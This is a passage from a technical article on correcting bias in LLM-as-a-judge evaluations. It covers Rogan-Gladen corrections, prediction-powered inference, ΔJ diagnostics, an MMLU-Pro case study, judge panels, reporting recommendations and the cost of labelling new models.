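Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the error that borrowed rates introduce. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus the borrowed values, and $J$ comes from the borrowed values, then

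$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

For model B this is $0.9 \times 0.10 / 0.85$, or 10.6 points. At a harm rate of 10%, a difference in specificity distorts the comparison nine times as much as an equal difference in sensitivity. When a truthfulness judge scores models that are right about 75% of the time, a difference in sensitivity distorts the comparison three times as much as an equal difference in specificity.

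### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. The researcher takes the judge's score on a large set of responses and subtracts the judge's average error on a small labelled set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\hat{\theta}_{PPI} = \hat{p}_{test} - (\hat{p}_{cal} - \bar{Y}_{cal})$$

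where $\hat{p}_{test}$ is the judge's score on the unlabelled responses, $\hat{p}_{cal}$ is its score on the labelled ones and $\bar{Y}_{cal}$ is the average of their trusted labels (1 for positive, 0 for negative). Suppose the judge flags 22.5% of B's responses. People label 400 of them, chosen at random, and call 40 harmful, while the judge flags 90 of the same 400. The judge's average error is 50/400, or 12.5 points, and the corrected rate is 10%.

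If the labelled responses are a random sample of the model's responses, the judge's average error should be the same in both sets, so subtracting it corrects the score however biased the judge is. The labelled responses have to come from the model under test, because even a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on every model has a different average error when the true rates differ. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a judge overstates the harmful rate by 3.5 points for model A, which is harmful 10% of the time, and by 2 points for model B, which is harmful 20% of the time. Subtracting A's 3.5 points from B's measured 22% would give 18.5% instead of the true 20%.

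A refinement called PPI++ sets how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat{\theta}_{PPI++} = \bar{Y}_{cal} + \lambda(\hat{p}_{test} - \hat{p}_{cal})$$

PPI++ is ordinary PPI when $\lambda = 1$ and ignores the judge when $\lambda = 0$. The best $\lambda$ approaches zero as the judge approaches chance, so with a bad judge the estimate is close to the average of the labels, which is imprecise but unbiased. The Rogan-Gladen formula becomes very unstable in this case because it divides by $J$, which also approaches zero. Fiedler also checked whether PPI++ could share one model's labels across several models. It would need $\lambda = 1/J$ to be unbiased, which would make it identical to the Rogan-Gladen formula.

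### J and ΔJ as warning signs

Fiedler proposes checking two numbers before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is $J$ for each model, because a low $J$ makes any correction unstable. The second is $\Delta J$ between the two models, with a confidence interval. Using the same error rates for both models is not defensible if the interval excludes zero, and may still be wrong if it includes zero.

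The simulations compare two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points, using a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. In one set, Fiedler held $\Delta J$ at 0.05 and lowered $J$. The 95% intervals from the shared correction missed the true gap too often even at moderate $J$, and more often as $J$ fell. In the other set, $J$ was 0.3 on the first model and $\Delta J$ rose from zero. By the time $\Delta J$ reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels kept close to 95% coverage throughout, but the simulated data met all its assumptions, and real data may not.

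$\Delta J$ can be close to zero even when the judge's error rates differ between models, because differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel. In the TruthfulQA figures, GPT-judge had a $J$ of 0.78 on GPT-3 350M and 0.79 on UnifiedQA 220M, but it was more lenient with UnifiedQA. People called 56.9% of UnifiedQA's answers true, and the judge called 59.1% true. Correcting the judge's figure with its error rates on GPT-3 gives about 67%, which increases the overestimate from about 2 points to about 10.

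$\Delta J$ is also noisy. Suppose people label 400 responses from each of models A and B, and 40 in each set are harmful. If the sample matches the true error rates, $\Delta J$ is 0.10 with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.24, which includes zero and so doesn't clearly show that judge error differs. The difference in specificity alone is also 0.10, but its interval runs only from 0.06 to 0.14. $\Delta J$ obscures this difference because it also depends on sensitivity, which is estimated from only 40 harmful responses per model. It would be better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately and put both into the bias formula.

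### The MMLU-Pro case

Fiedler then tested the corrections on real answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B generated the answers, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged them. Each judge read a generator's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

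The shared correction used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a newcomer. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction used twice as many. All the gaps are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's:

| Subject and judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw | Shared correction | Separate correction | PPI++ |
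|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral | 0.094 | 0.382 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.181 | 0.528 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
| Maths, Mistral | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Law, Mistral | 0.142 | 0.184 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
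| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.393 | 0.486 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral | 0.342 | 0.446 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.366 | 0.428 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but Mistral's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3 points). The corrected result looks certain because the interval excludes zero, yet it has the wrong sign. The correction only divided the raw gap by Qwen's $J$ (−0.127/0.382 ≈ −0.33).

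Fiedler's table of error rates suggests that the judges' performance differs between models mainly in sensitivity, although the discussion stresses their low specificity on Gemma 3. Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was poor on both models (39.5% and 34.8%). Some of the sensitivity gap may not be judge error in the usual sense. The prompt told the judges to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, while the answer key records only whether the final letter was correct. If Gemma 3 often reached the correct letter with insufficient reasoning, the judges were following their instructions when they rejected those answers.

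The diagnostics clearly flagged the problem in biology, where the interval for $\Delta J$ excluded zero with both judges, but not in maths. There, the two models were practically tied, $J$ was moderate, and both intervals for $\Delta J$ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Checking sensitivity separately would have helped with the Mistral judge, whose sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma 3, with an interval from 2.1 to 9.9 points. With the Gemma 4 judge, the interval for the difference in sensitivity just included zero, so that check could have missed the problem too.

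In all eight rows, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw score. PPI++ is closer to the truth than the raw score in six. In the other two, the raw gap was accurate only because the judge's errors on the two models happened to nearly cancel. The eight rows aren't independent tests, since both judges scored the same answers. Fiedler also chose two models of similar accuracy, so a small bias can easily reverse their order. With a real gap of 30 points and a fairly stable judge, a shared correction could well improve on the raw scores.

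### Limits of separate calibration

Separate labels for each model remove the need to assume invariance but don't guarantee a good estimate. In biology, the separate Rogan-Gladen correction with the Mistral judge had an interval from −0.635 to +0.528, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overstated the gap by 9 to 10 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

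An unlucky split of the questions probably explains much of the PPI++ error. When $J$ is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions. Its estimates were almost the same with both judges, as we would expect if the estimates depended mainly on the labels. A larger calibration set would reduce this problem.

Small samples can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. It estimated specificity for one catalogue from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Three labels can only give a specificity estimate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and at 67% the formula turns any judge score below 33% into a negative rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If the judge's score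 is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate can't be above zero, whatever the error rates are.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested the correction across prompts rather than generators. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that either asked them to reconsider or pressed them to answer. An automated scorer flagged unsupported claims. Its pooled F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt conditions. With only 48 responses per condition, chance could explain the range ($p = 0.11$).

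For one pair of prompts, the difference in the scorer's results was 11.3 points. Correcting each condition with its own error rates reduced this to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton also had two other language models label the 300 matched cases in each condition directly. The primary rater's labels gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8, and the secondary rater's gave 10.7. Neither rater was human, so we can't treat their labels as the truth, but the primary rater's interval was much narrower than the corrected one. If a comparison is small enough to label in full, on the same prompts for both models, direct labeling is better than correcting the scores.

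### Bounds and added noise

Other remedies replace the invariance assumption with a different one:

| Remedy | Labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | One model | Sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | Every model | Error rates on the labelled responses hold for the rest, and $J$ is well above zero |
| PPI and PPI++ | Every model | The labelled responses are a random sample |
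| Bounded error rates | Every model | The true error rates lie within the bounds |
| Bias-bounded evaluation | None | Rewriting or reformatting responses reveals the bias |
| Panel of judges | None | The judges' biases differ and cancel out |

Bounds are useful when labels are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a 75% credible interval from the labelled data, which narrows as labels accumulate. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to comparable methods. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative. If the bounds are wrong, the estimate is biased, a risk Shen and colleagues accept to reduce noise. All their labelled responses come from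 the model under test. Using bounds from another model would reintroduce the invariance assumption in a weaker form.

A researcher can also use bounds to show how little we can infer from a raw score. Suppose we know only that the judge's sensitivity on B is 90% and its specificity is between 80% and 95%. Then B's score of 22.5% is compatible with any true harm rate from about 4% to 21%. That range is too wide to rank B against A, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a single corrected rate of 20.6%.

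Bias-bounded evaluation, from Feuer and colleagues, works on the scores themselves. The researcher makes small changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting a response, and measures how far the judge's scores move. The method then adds random noise, and sometimes pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, until

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big] \le \delta$$

Here $M(D)$ is the final set of scores, $M(D')$ is the set after one of those changes, and $\tau$ and $\delta$ are limits the researcher chooses. In tests with four judges, the scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

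The guarantee covers one fixed set of responses, the changes tested, and unknown biases whose effect is no greater than that of those changes. It is poorly suited to comparing model families, because we can't change who wrote a response and keep everything else the same. Adding noise that averages zero also leaves any average bias in place, so if a judge takes 5 points off every response from one family, the noisy scores will still be 5 points too low on average. Shrinking the scores would reduce this penalty, but it would reduce real differences by the same proportion.

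### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from several developers can dilute one judge's preference for its own family. Its membership matters, since a judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes in *Who Judges Matters*. But a panel helps only with errors its members don't share.

Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 5% of model A's harmless responses and 15% of model B's, and the panel decides by majority. If the judges' errors are independent, the panel wrongly flags 0.7% of A's harmless responses and 6.1% of B's, so the gap between the models falls from 10 percentage points to about 5. If all three judges wrongly flag the same responses, the gap stays at 10. Averaging the three judges' flag rates instead of taking a majority would leave the gap at 10 in both cases.

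Correlated errors also make a panel smaller than it looks. If the errors of $k$ equally good judges have an average correlation of $r$, the average of their scores has about as much random error as the average of

$$k_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

The similar mistakes that Goel and colleagues found across developers, and the near-unanimous errors in the March 2026 safety audit, suggest the correlation is well above zero. Fiedler's biology results are another example. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B come from different developers, yet both accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and at least 97.5% of Qwen's. A panel of these two judges would have put the weaker model ahead by about 12 points. None of these studies gives a value of $r$ for safety judges across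 current generators, so we can't say how many independent votes a typical panel has.

### What to report

Official guidance covers part of the problem. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgments on a representative sample, keep the judge's logs, and consider using several judges and PPI. It also advises using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. But a judge applying the same rubric can have different error rates on different models, so this does not ensure, as the document claims, that the comparison is of outputs and not of how they were judged.

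*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises AI 800-3, a statistical report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026. NIST advises evaluators to state their assumptions and say whether they are estimating accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need wider intervals, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary doesn't mention judge error, and a statistical model fitted to a judge's verdicts will treat the judge's bias against one generator as lower ability. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, introduced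 a draft of companion guidance, AI 800-2, on running and reporting such tests.

Fiedler's seven recommendations deal with judge error directly. A report should:

1. name the quantity it estimates and say whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method;
2. treat a single model's score and a comparison between models as separate problems;
3. give the size of the calibration set and justify any sharing between models;
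4. give confidence intervals and explain which sources of randomness they include;
5. give sensitivity, specificity and $J$, with intervals;
6. give $\Delta J$ with an interval for every comparison;
7. make a weaker claim when these numbers look bad, and not go looking for the method with the most favourable result.

For the reasons above, the differences in sensitivity and specificity should appear next to $\Delta J$. The raw counts for each generator are even more useful, because readers can calculate everything else from them. For the two models in the illustration, with 5,000 responses each, the table might look like this:

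| Illustration, not data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Responses labelled at random | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 90% (77–96%) | 90% (77–96%) |
| Harmless responses cleared | 342 of 360 | 306 of 360 |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95% (92–97%) | 85% (81–88%) |
| Harm rate, PPI++ (95% interval) | 10.0% (7.9–12.1%) | 10.0% (7.5–12.5%) |

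Researchers also have to report how they chose the responses to label. For one prompt, Crayton's scorer had a precision of 67% on a sample chosen to be difficult and 96% on a balanced one. Anyone who used the first figure to correct ordinary scores would overcorrect. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) surveyed 24 papers and found that they rarely explain how they handled ties, invalid outputs and abstentions. If one model family abstains more often, the way abstentions are handled can by itself change that family's score.

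### The cost of labelling new models

Developers release new models every few weeks, and each one needs its own labels. The number needed can be calculated from the variance formulas in Lee et al. and Chen et al. The next table assumes a true harm rate of 10%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an unlimited number of judged responses. The target is a 95% interval of ±3 percentage points.

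| Method | Labels per model |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 384 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | 306 |
| PPI | 230 |
| PPI++ | 170 |

Feuer and colleagues cite a more general limit on debiasing, which can at best halve the number of true labels needed when the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. Developers of a new frontier model will often face this limit because the available judges are no better than the model.

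Evaluating one new model every two weeks with PPI++ would require about 4,400 labels a year for one benchmark, and three times as many ratings if three people label each response. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score. A large developer can easily afford these labels, but it is harder for an academic group that runs a public leaderboard with several categories of harm.

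One way to save labels is to reuse the old error rates and check them on a small sample from each new model, but a small sample reliably detects only large changes. If the judge's usual specificity is known to be 95%, about 55 harmless responses are enough to detect a drop to 85% with 80% power, but detecting a drop to 90% takes about 185. An undetected drop to 90% would inflate the corrected harm rate by 5 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. A check sensitive enough to justify reusing the old error rates therefore needs at least as many labels as the 170 that PPI++ needs to estimate the new model's harm rate directly.

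Replacing the judge takes much less work than adding a model, because a researcher who has kept the labelled responses can run the new judge on them and measure its error rates without any new human labelling. For new models, it makes sense to collect labels where a decision depends on them, such as for two models with nearly equal scores or one close to a release threshold, and to mark the other scores as uncorrected.
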